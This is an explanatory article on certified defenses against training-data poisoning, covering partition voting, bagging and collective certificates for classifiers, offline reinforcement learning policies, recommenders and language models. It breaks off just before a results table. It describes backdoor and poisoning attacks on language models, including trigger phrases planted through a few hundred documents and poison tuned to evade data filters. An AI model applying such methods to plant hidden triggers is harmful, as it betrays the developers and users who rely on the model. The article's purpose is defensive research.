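# Certified defenses against data poisoning for reinforcement learning, recommender systems and language models

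## What does a certified defense against data poisoning promise?

Data poisoning means changing, adding or removing training data to alter how the trained model behaves. A certified defense is a way of training and running a model that comes with a proof that, for a given input, the output will stay the same as long as the attacker changes, adds or removes no more than a stated number of training items. Researchers developed the best-known certified defenses around 2020 for image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual method is to train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their outputs by vote. Later work applies this method to policies that control agents, to recommender systems and to language models. These systems may output a sequence of actions, a ranked list or free text, which makes it less obvious what the models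 should vote on.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Most developers train on data that other people produced, such as web pages, product ratings or labels from contractors. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack targeted software that generated signatures of computer worms. Some attacks make a model worse overall, while others target a few chosen inputs. Outside the laboratory, attackers in several large campaigns sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through.

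A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants through poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the test inputs may not contain the trigger.

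A small number of poisoned documents can compromise a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents where gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. A count of items is therefore a sensible measure of an attacker's strength, and it is the measure that certificates use.

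### Tested against known attacks, or proved against all of them

Many defenses try to find and remove poisoned data before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters and found that the existing attacks they tried could not get past them. They then designed attacks to evade the filters. For instance, a filter that discards points far from their nearest neighbours does not catch poisoned points that sit close together. They wrote other filters as constraints in an optimisation problem, so that any solution would be poisoned data that passed the filters. With the filters in place, 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

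Attackers and filter designers are still competing. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a better filter, the central difficulty is still that attackers can tune their poison to remove the features that would reveal it.

Testing suspect data by fine-tuning a model on it alone can also miss poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on only those lists never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts.

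A certificate proves that a stated property of the output holds under every attack within a poisoning budget k, the largest number of changes the attacker can make to the training data. The proof does not depend on recognising poison, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover an attacker who can make k + 1 changes, who may succeed or fail. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that earlier proofs had mostly bounded a classifier's average accuracy, assuming that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. Their own certificates each apply to a single input and do not need this assumption.

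### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

The method, DPA for short, takes four steps.

1. Compute a hash of every training example, meaning a number that depends on that example and on nothing else. Divide by S, the number of pieces wanted, and use the remainder to assign the example to one of S non-overlapping shards. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. Train one base model on each shard. Sort the shard's examples into a fixed order first and fix the random seed, so that the same shard always yields exactly the same model.
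3. Show a new input to all S base models. Each casts one vote for a class.
4. Output the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The proof fails without the sorting and the seeds. Neural networks normally start from random weights and read their examples in random order, so a model could come out differently even if nobody had touched its data. Anything else that the base models share could let one poisoned example affect several of them. Levine and Feizi noticed that the training code they had borrowed rescaled images using constants from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have affected every model. They recomputed the constants separately for each shard.

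The guarantee rests on the vote margin, the number of votes for the winner minus the number for the runner-up. If the margin is at least 2k + 1, no attack that adds or removes up to k examples changes the output. The proof is short:

- Adding or removing an example changes only the shard to which its hash assigns it. All other examples stay where they were, so k additions and removals change at most k shards.
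- An unchanged shard yields the same base model and therefore the same vote. At most k votes change.
- At worst, a changed vote leaves the winner and goes to a rival, which cuts the winner's lead over that rival by two. After k such changes the lead has shrunk by at most 2k.
- A lead that began at 2k + 1 or more is still at least one. The winner led every other class by at least as much as it led the runner-up, so no class can overtake it.

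Suppose 25 shards vote 15, 7 and 3 for three classes. The margin is 8, and the largest k for which 2k + 1 does not exceed 8 is 3. If an attacker moves three votes from the winner to the runner-up, the count becomes 12 to 10 and the output does not change. Moving a fourth vote makes it 11 to 11, and the tie goes to the class with the lower number. The certified radius, the largest budget for which the proof holds, is therefore 3 in general, and 4 if the original winner has a lower number than the runner-up.

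The proof assumes that an attacker who changes a single training example gains full control of a base model. This is pessimistic, since one bad example among hundreds often has no effect. But the assumption lets the defender use deep networks as base models, without knowing how they work internally.

### What counts as one change

Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the size of the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned datasets, which is the number of examples that appear in one but not the other. Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change, and replacing an example counts as two because it combines a deletion and an insertion.

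Counting a replacement as two changes matches how the hash assigns examples to shards. Each version of an example belongs to exactly one shard, so inserting or deleting it changes only that shard. Editing a picture can change its hash and move it to another shard, which changes both shards. A radius of 3 therefore covers three insertions, or one replacement and one insertion, but not two replacements. If attackers can alter only the labels, the defender can leave the label out of the hash. An example whose label is flipped then stays in the same shard, so the flip counts as one change.

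*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives the general condition for data other than images. Items may depend on one another, as the nodes of a graph do, as long as the shard an item is assigned to never depends on the value of another item. Votes must also be countable, which is easy with ten classes and much harder with sequences and lists.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the training data need not be clean to begin with. The defender trains on the available data and counts the votes. A radius of 3 means that every dataset within three changes of this one gives the same output. If an attacker has already added three examples, the clean dataset is within three changes, so training on it would have given the same output.

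The same proof covers backdoors if the trigger does not work without poisoned training data, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly. A certificate for an input that carries a trigger then means that the ensemble gives it the same output as an unpoisoned ensemble would. Vote counting does not help if the trigger also fools cleanly trained models. For that case, Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add random noise to training and test inputs so that their certificates also tolerate a bounded change to the test input.

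### Unchanged does not mean correct

If 15 of 25 base models vote for the wrong class, that answer gets the same certificate as a correct one would. A large share of certified predictions can therefore be wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, split CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, into 100 shards. They used vote margins to certify 7,685 of 10,000 test predictions against an attacker with a budget of five, but only 5,396 of those predictions were correct. The other 2,289 were wrong, and no attacker with that budget could have changed them.

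For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble answers correctly and whose certified radius is at least k. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget. For generated text, a guarantee that nothing changes may not be the right one to seek. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish this guarantee (stability) from the guarantee that a particular harmful output does not appear (validity).

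### More shards, weaker models

With S shards, the certified radius cannot exceed S/2, and it reaches S/2 only if the vote is unanimous. Large radii therefore need many shards. But each example helps train only one base model, so adding shards leaves less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The last column gives the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

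| Dataset | Shards | Examples per shard (about) | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Budget certified for half the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

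Voting works well on handwritten digits, where a base model trained on twenty examples is right half the time and three thousand such models together reach 93% accuracy. Photographs are harder, and going from 50 shards to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the typical certified radius. The method is still far from the scale of language models. Certifying one output against the insertion of 250 documents, the number used by Souly and colleagues, would take at least 500 models in complete agreement, each trained on its own shard of at most a five-hundredth of the data.

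The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n, and no more. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) with the most data-efficient base learner comes within a constant factor of that limit. If the conjecture is true, large improvements will have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

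Trusted images help when only the labels are suspect, because every base model can learn from all the images without their labels and then use the labels in its own shard. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on CIFAR-10, this variant kept 89.02% accuracy with 1,000 shards, and its predictions for half the test images withstood 392 flipped labels.

Another way to get a stronger guarantee is to drop the assumption that a single change controls a base model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many label flips it takes to change each base model's vote, then found the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, 10 shards certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more label flips at the median than 1,000 shards under the usual vote count. The result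 applies only to idealised, infinitely wide networks and attacks on labels, so it does not yet justify giving up large ensembles in other settings.

### Random subsets instead of shards

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved a similar guarantee for bagging, an older ensemble method. Each base model trains on a random subset of m examples drawn with replacement from all n, so one example may appear in several subsets or in none. The ensemble outputs the class that a base model trained on a random subset is most likely to predict.

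Suppose an attacker modifies k of the n examples. A random subset of m examples avoids all of them with probability (1 − k/n)^m, so a share q = 1 − (1 − k/n)^m of the subsets contains poison. In the worst case, every model trained on a poisoned subset switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up. Apart from small rounding terms, the output cannot change if the gap between the two classes' probabilities exceeds 2q, with the same factor of two as in the proof for shards. On MNIST with subsets of 100 examples and 100 modified examples, q is about 15%, so the gap has to exceed about 31 percentage points. The certified accuracy was 91.1%, which is the share of test images that were classified correctly with a large enough gap. Jia and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius without assumptions about how the base models learn.

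The subset size m controls the same tradeoff as the number of shards in DPA. Larger subsets improve accuracy on clean data but make certified accuracy fall faster as the budget grows.

Training a model on every possible subset is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on random subsets and estimated the class probabilities from their votes, with a margin for sampling error. The method abstains when the estimates do not separate the top two classes. Because the probabilities are estimated, the guarantee is probabilistic. The chance that at least one certificate in the test set is wrong is at most α, which they set to 0.001. That chance comes from the defender's random draws and does not depend on what the attacker does.

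Jia and colleagues count a modified example as one change and DPA counts it as two, so their published radii are not directly comparable. The two schemes expose similar shares of their base models to poisoned data. In Levine and Feizi's example with 60,000 examples, 50 labels per base model and 200 flipped labels, random draws expose 15.4% of the base models to a flipped label, and fixed shards expose at most 16.7%. The fixed shards' worst case is slightly higher, but they give a certificate with no chance of failure.

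### One budget, many inputs

The certificates so far treat each input separately, as if the attacker could poison the dataset differently for each one. In practice, the attacker poisons a single dataset that affects all the inputs. A collective certificate gives a proven upper bound on how many outputs in a set one attack, with one budget, can change at once.

Take three shards, three inputs and two classes, A and B, with the following votes:

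| | Shard 1 | Shard 2 | Shard 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | A | A | B | A |
| Input 2 | B | A | A | A |
| Input 3 | A | B | A | A |

Each of the three outputs is A by two votes to one, so one changed vote can overturn it, and none of them has an individual certificate for k = 1. But an attacker with a budget of one controls only one shard. Shard 1 can change the outputs for inputs 1 and 3, shard 2 those for inputs 1 and 2, and shard 3 those for inputs 2 and 3. At least one output therefore stays the same whichever shard the attacker picks. With a budget of two, the attacker can change all three.

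Chen and colleagues turned this reasoning into an optimisation problem. Each shard gets a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes it, the budget limits the number of yeses, and a solver looks for the choice that changes the most predictions. Because the exact problem is too hard for large test sets, they split the test set into small groups, solved each group as if the attacker could spend the full budget on it alone, and added up the damage. The sum is never less than the damage a real attack could do, so the certificate remains valid. On CIFAR-10 with 100 shards and a budget of five, the number of predictions certified not to change rose from 7,685 to 8,137, so the number that an attack might change fell by about a fifth. At a budget of 25, it fell by about 5%.

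The drawback of a collective certificate is that it does not identify which predictions will withstand an attack. In the table above, an attacker with one change can break the prediction for whichever input matters most, and the proof rules out only the loss of all three predictions.

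## Why is voting harder when the output is a sequence, a list or free text?

An image classifier's base models all choose from the same short list of classes, so their votes concentrate on a few options. The class chosen for one image also has no effect on the next. When models write a paragraph or steer a vehicle, their votes can spread over many possible outputs, and each choice affects later ones.

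### Votes scatter

Suppose base models vote on whole answers, and two votes count as the same only if the texts match token for token. If each base model produces each expected token with probability 0.95, independently of everything else, it reproduces a 50-token answer exactly with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%.

| Length of the answer (tokens) | Chance that one base model reproduces it | Expected votes out of 20 |
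|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19.0 |
| 10 | 60% | 12.0 |
| 20 | 36% | 7.2 |
| 50 | 8% | 1.5 |

Even a certified radius of 1 requires a margin of three votes. Any model that doesn't produce the expected answer votes for some other text, so the runner-up has at least one vote and the winner needs at least four. At 50 tokens, the expected answer gets four or more votes only about 6% of the time.

Real errors are less evenly spread than this. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier measurements to argue that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become more predictable as a text goes on. If only five of the 50 tokens were uncertain, the chance of an exact match would be 77%, or about 15 votes out of 20. But their argument is about whether an answer is correct, and they treat a swapped synonym as harmless, whereas a vote on exact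 text counts it as a different answer.

Very small differences between models are enough to split the vote. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. The models always chose the most probable token, yet between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the test. Base models trained on different shards differ by much more than rounding. When the models wrote programs, the results of running them differed less often than the text. One model, which solves about half of a set of coding problems, wrote identical text in both formats for 26.2% of the problems, but the outcome of running the code was the same for 97.6%.

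Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, drew 64 answers to each open-ended prompt from a small model trained to follow instructions, and grouped them by meaning. On a typical prompt, almost all 64 fell into one group. Separately trained models, however, can settle on different wordings. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, trained two models to end every response with a joke, which one introduced with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". When they generated text using only the probability that both models gave to each token, 5 of 128 responses contained one of the two labels. When they also counted similar wordings as support for each other, the number rose to 111.

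Grouping answers before counting them is therefore an obvious remedy, and *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) uses it to choose among summaries and programs. But grouping can break the proof. In Deep Partition Aggregation, a poisoned base model changes only its own vote. Ahmed and Elafifi's method uses all the answers to a prompt to set the boundaries between groups, so a single poisoned answer could change how the others are grouped. The proof still works if a fixed rule sorts each answer without reference to the others. Maths solutions can be sorted by their final number, and programs by which of a fixed set of tests they pass, but most prose has no such rule.

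### A changed step affects every later step

Voting on one token at a time removes most of the scattering. In the example above, the expected token gets 19 of 20 votes on average, and a vote of 19 to 1 has a certified radius of 8. But each winning token becomes part of the base models' input for the next vote. Ghitu and Wicker point out that a certificate for token 10 therefore applies only if the first nine tokens did not change. If one of them did, the base models are voting on a different input, for which nobody has computed a certificate.

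Policies have the same problem, because each action affects what the agent meets next. Take a delivery cart controlled by 11 base policies, which earns one point for each correct action. With clean training data, the votes along its route are as follows:

| Step | Situation | Votes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At a junction | 6 left, 5 right | 0 |
| 2 | In the left corridor | 11 forward, 0 stop | 5 |
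| 3 | At the delivery door | 10 stop, 1 forward | 4 |

An attacker with a budget of one can leave the cart with no points at all, even though the large radii for steps 2 and 3 seem to guarantee it two. One poisoned trajectory (a recorded episode in the training data) can change one vote at the junction and send the cart to the right. The cart then never enters the left corridor, which is where those radii apply. If the training data contain nothing about the right corridor, all the base policies may choose badly there, including the ten that the attacker never touched.

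The separate certificates do combine if every step on the clean route has a radius of at least k. The first action cannot change, so the second vote has the same input and cannot change either, and so on to the end. (For a policy, the environment must also respond in the same way each time.) The radius for the whole route is that of its weakest step, so long outputs are harder to certify. If each token independently had a 98% chance of withstanding a given budget, only 36% of 50-token answers would withstand it in full. Researchers therefore also measure the horizon, the number of consecutive tokens from the start of a response for which the certificate holds.

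A changed step does more damage if the model doesn't recover from it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, noted that when an agent learns by copying an expert, its own actions determine what it observes later. This violates the usual assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 20 steps loses 0.2 steps on average if it recovers at once, and about two if it never recovers. Without recovery, the loss grows with the square of the number of steps, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth without further assumptions.

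Language models sometimes recover from errors in their earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no better at resisting this. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. That is encouraging in practice, but evidence that models usually recover is not enough for a certificate, which has to cover the worst case.

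To prove something about what happens after a change, the defender has to follow the sequences of actions that the attacker could cause. With two possible actions at every step, there are eight sequences after three steps and more than a billion after thirty. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches a tree of these sequences for the lowest total reward, leaving out actions that the attacker's budget is too small to cause.

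A similar difficulty arises when the attacker alters a trained policy's observations at run time. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a two-step example in which the agent's first action reveals information that the attacker uses to choose the second alteration. A certificate designed for single inputs does not cover an attacker who adapts between steps.

### A list can be partly right

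A shop that recommends ten of its 1,000 products has about 2.6 × 10^23 possible selections, so votes for whole lists would also be split among many candidates. A list that keeps nine of its ten items is still nearly as useful, and a guarantee that covers only the exact list would not reflect this. Counting votes for each item therefore makes more sense.

Suppose five base models each recommend three films. Films A and B get five votes each, C gets two, and D, E and F get one each, so the ensemble recommends A, B and C. An attacker who controls one base model can move its three votes to other films. C can then fall to one vote while D rises to two, so the exact list can't be certified even against an attacker who controls a single model. But A and B keep at least four votes each, and no other film can get more than three, so the ensemble will still recommend both.

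*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that at least r of the N recommended items remain on the list, where r depends on how many fake users the attacker adds. This guarantee helps against attacks that aim to make recommendations worse overall. It helps less against a seller who wants to promote one film, because the seller needs only one of the places that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Overlap is one of several ways to measure how much an output has changed. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, certify that a structured output, such as a set or an image, changes by no more than a small distance when an attacker slightly alters the model's input (rather than its training data). One of their measures for sets is the number of shared items divided by the number that appear in either set. Replacing C with D in the example gives 2/4, or 0.5. Such measures suit text less well,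 since removing the word "not" from a 50-word instruction can reverse its meaning while leaving the other 49 words unchanged.

### Sampled votes change without an attack

The vote-margin proof assumes that an unchanged shard always yields the same vote. Language models usually break this assumption because they sample each token at random from the probabilities they compute. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token.

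Suppose 20 base models each choose token A with probability 0.7 and token B with probability 0.3. The average vote is 14 to 6, which has a certified radius of 3. In an ordinary run, A may get anywhere from 12 to 16 votes, which gives a radius from 1 to 5. In about 5% of runs, A gets ten votes or fewer and has no majority, even without an attack.

One solution is to fix the randomness, for example by computing the random seed from the prompt and the base model's index. An unpoisoned model then always casts the same vote on the same input, so the proof still holds. Ghitu and Wicker sampled their votes at nonzero temperatures (0.25 and 0.15), so their certificates apply to a repeatable output only if the random draws are also fixed.

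Setting the temperature to zero does not quite make a model's output repeatable. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one model run 1,000 times at temperature zero on the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 of the texts gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. Software that kept the order fixed made all 1,000 texts identical, but it was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a separate test. The defender must also keep to one number format, because Du and colleagues found that the standard tools for repeatable runs do not make results in two formats agree.

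The other solution is to guarantee bounds on the probabilities. If the ensemble averages the probabilities from its 20 models, each poisoned model can change the average for any token by at most 1/20. Three poisoned models can at most lower A from 0.70 to 0.55 and raise B from 0.30 to 0.45, so A remains more likely, although a single draw can still produce B.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Because of these difficulties, researchers prove different guarantees for different kinds of output. For policies, Wu and colleagues guarantee either that the action in a given situation does not change or that the total reward does not fall below a stated floor. For recommendations, the usual guarantee is a minimum overlap with the clean list. For text, Ghitu and Wicker add a validity guarantee, which rules out only a specified harm.

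| Guarantee | Example | What the attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| An unchanged step | The cart still turns left at the junction | Change a later step that has a smaller radius, and everything after it |
| A floor on a score | The cart still earns at least two points | Choose which route it takes to earn them |
| A minimum overlap with the clean answer | At least two of the three films remain | Put a film of their choice in the third place |
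| The absence of a specified harm | The answer does not tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia | Change anything else, including in harmful ways that nobody specified |

If poisoning cannot change any step of an output, it also cannot change the output's score or its overlap with the clean answer, or make a harmless answer harmful. These three guarantees are weaker than the guarantee that no step changes, and a defender can sometimes prove them for poisoning budgets at which some step could change.

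## Can a policy learned from poisoned trajectories be proved to take the same action?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the current screen of a video game, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. Many agents learn their policy by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent learns only from logged trajectories, which record the states, actions and rewards of past episodes. Offline learning is useful for hospitals, cars and robots, where trial and error could do harm.

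The developer often doesn't know who or what produced the logs. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists dataset poisoning as one of two practical ways to plant a backdoor in a robot's controller, and one of the attacks it lists targets offline reinforcement learning. The agent also can't check a suspicious log entry by trying the action itself. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack on the logs' coverage. The logs have to cover the situations the finished policy will encounter, and errors grow exponentially when coverage of whole sequences is poor.

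### One base policy per shard

Wu and colleagues published the first practical certificates for this setting in 2022. Their method, COPA, adapts Deep Partition Aggregation by treating a whole trajectory as one item. As with images, replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, no matter how many of its steps the attacker rewrites.

Wu and colleagues hashed each video-game episode by adding up the pixel values of all its frames. The states in a driving simulator are lists of positions and speeds, so they first converted these numbers to integers. They trained one base policy on each shard of the data, and these policies vote on every action.

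The certificate covers per-state action stability, meaning that no attack within the certified radius changes the action the combined policy takes in a given state. It doesn't guarantee a good total reward, which needs a separate certificate, but it suits decisions where one wrong action is enough to cause harm, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian.

### Voting on the current state

PARL (Per-State Partition Aggregation), the simplest of the three voting rules, takes the action with the most votes in the current state. The majority-vote proof for image classifiers applies unchanged, so the radius is half the vote margin, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the margin is reduced by one vote before halving.

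Wu and colleagues call weak points like the junction on the delivery cart's route "bottleneck states." In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, the paddle's movements matter little while the ball is flying away but a great deal when it is about to reach the paddle.

### Borrowing votes from earlier states

If the right action rarely changes between consecutive states, votes from the last few states are also evidence about which action is right in the current one. TPARL (Temporal Partition Aggregation) therefore adds up the votes over the last W states, including the current one, and takes the action with the highest total.

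Wu and colleagues give an example with six base policies and two actions, A and B, where A wins ties:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Votes for B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under PARL, A wins step 7 only on the tie-break, so a single changed vote would make B win and the radius is 0. With a window of seven steps, TPARL counts 36 votes for A and 6 for B. The attacker's best targets are the three base policies that voted for A all seven times. Corrupting one of them moves seven votes from A to B, which cuts A's lead of 30 by 14. After two such changes A still leads by 22 to 20, but a third puts B ahead, so the radius is 2.

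The example also shows why dividing the lead by two no longer works. A corrupted base policy casts W votes in the window and can change all of them, so it can cut the lead by as much as 2W. Dividing the lead by 2W gives a valid radius, but often one that is too small, because not every base policy can reduce the lead that much. For example, corrupting a policy that already voted for B throughout the window doesn't reduce the lead at all.

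The exact certificate works out the damage separately for each base policy. If base policy i gave A x votes in the window and gave B y votes, corrupting it can remove those x votes and raise its votes for B from y to W. The lead shrinks by

h = x + W − y.

The defender sorts these values from largest to smallest and adds up as many as possible, in that order, without exceeding A's lead over B (minus one if B would win a tie). The number of values added is the radius against B. The defender repeats this for each remaining action and keeps the smallest radius.

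Suppose three base policies each vote for A four times and then for B once, over a window of W = 5. A leads by 12 votes to 3. Dividing the lead of 9 by 2W = 10 and rounding down gives a radius of 0. But corrupting one policy can take only 4 votes from A and add only 4 to B, which cuts the lead by 8 and leaves A ahead. Corrupting two can cut the lead by 16, so the true radius is 1.

### When pooling hurts

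Dividing the lead by 2W is the same as halving the average lead per state, so pooling tends to help when the neighbouring states have larger leads for the same action and to hurt when they have smaller ones. Suppose all ten base policies vote for A now, but the same four voted for B in each of the three previous states. If A wins ties, PARL's radius is 5. With a window of four, A leads by 28 to 12. Corrupting one of the six policies that always voted for A can cut that lead by 8, so the radius falls to 2.

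Pooling can also produce the wrong action. For example, the 11 base policies of the delivery cart from the previous section might all vote "forward" for the three steps before the junction, where six then vote "left" and five vote "right". With a window of four, "forward" has 33 votes, "left" has six and "right" has five, so the cart drives into the wall. The radius at the junction rises from 0 to 3, so the cart would still drive into the wall if an attacker made up to three changes.

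DPARL (Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation) chooses a new window length at each step. It considers every length up to a maximum and uses the one with the largest average lead per state. In the example with six base policies and a maximum of eight, it picks all eight steps, where A leads by 42 votes to 6, an average lead of 4.5 votes per state.

Because DPARL chooses its window, an attacker can change its action either by changing the vote within that window or by making DPARL choose a different one. Corrupting two of the base policies that always chose A leaves A ahead by 26 to 22 over the eight steps, an average lead of half a vote per step. But B leads by 5 to 1 at step 7 alone, so DPARL switches to the one-step window and outputs B. Its radius is 1, lower than TPARL's.

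A DPARL certificate must rule out both kinds of attack. The calculation starts with the TPARL radius for the chosen window. For every other window and rival action, it then finds how many base policies an attacker would have to corrupt to give that combination a larger average lead. The smallest of these numbers limits the radius.

### Could anyone prove a larger radius?

Wu and colleagues proved that the per-state radii for PARL and TPARL are tight. For any radius K that the formula gives, there is a learning algorithm and an attack with K + 1 changes that will alter the action. Their proof constructs a learner that finds the most similar state in its data and copies the action that earned the most there. The attacker adds a trajectory to each of K + 1 shards. The rival action earns an enormous reward in these trajectories, so the base policies trained on those shards all switch to it.

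No deep network behaves quite like that, so a real policy may withstand more changes than its certificate guarantees. Some environments are also harder to attack. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified class of environments, an attacker can force a chosen policy with little change to the rewards in some cases but not in others. A defender who wants a larger radius than the vote count gives has to prove something about the learning algorithm or the environment.

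The DPARL bound is valid but not tight, because the calculation uses the runner-up from before the attack to estimate how far the leads could move. Wu and colleagues left a tight version as an open problem.

### What the games showed

Wu and colleagues tested the three rules on Breakout, Freeway (a game about crossing a busy road) and Highway (a driving simulator). They trained base policies with DQN, which estimates the average future reward of each action, and with QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the whole distribution of that reward. The results below are for DQN with 50 shards, a window of four for TPARL and a maximum window of five for DPARL, averaged over 20 runs. The scores are for play without an attack.

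| | One policy trained on all the data | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, score | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Freeway, mean radius | none | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, score | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Breakout, mean radius | none | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Highway, score | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Highway, mean radius | none | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The game affected the mean radius far more than the voting rule did. In Freeway the right move is nearly always "forward", and the base policies mostly agree. The mean radius there was 16.8, about two-thirds of the largest possible with 50 shards. In Breakout the winning action usually led by only about five votes out of 50. The training algorithm made less difference than the game, although C51 did somewhat better than DQN under PARL in Breakout (2.4) and Highway (8.0).

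Pooling helped slightly in Freeway and did harm elsewhere. In Highway, the PARL policy changed its action at 56% of steps. The TPARL policy did so at only 26%, too rarely for traffic, and its score fell by more than half. TPARL was designed to protect bottleneck states, but it can do so only where the right action is the same as a moment earlier. The right action often changes when a ball is about to reach the paddle or a car ahead brakes.

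Increasing the number of shards from 30 to 50 raised PARL's mean radius with DQN from 9.9 to 16.8 in Freeway and from 1.1 to 2.1 in Breakout, with almost no change in score. Image classifiers lose accuracy when the shards get smaller, but these datasets were large enough (121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout) that each of the 50 shards still held thousands. Because the datasets were so large, even the largest radius at any step was only about 0.02% of the trajectories in Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout.

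Running the policies is also slower. An episode of Breakout took two seconds with a single policy and 108 seconds with DPARL and 50 base policies.

A mean radius can hide the step with the smallest radius, which limits the guarantee for the whole route. Radii measured on ordinary screens also don't apply to a screen that contains a backdoor trigger, where poisoned base policies may vote differently. The defender therefore has to count the votes in the state the agent encounters. This adds almost no work with PARL, which already counts the votes to choose an action.

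### Larger radii from noisy training

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) certifies actions without giving each base policy its own shard. The defender trains 50 policies, adding random noise to every update. This technique, taken from differential privacy, limits how much any one trajectory can influence the result. The policies vote, and the certificate covers the action that noisy training is most likely to produce. Because the defender estimates that action from a sample of 50 policies, each certificate holds with a probability of at least 99.9% rather than with certainty.

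They also ran PARL with 50 shards on their own data and compared it with their method at noise levels that gave similar scores. These are the results for DQN, with radii counted in trajectories:

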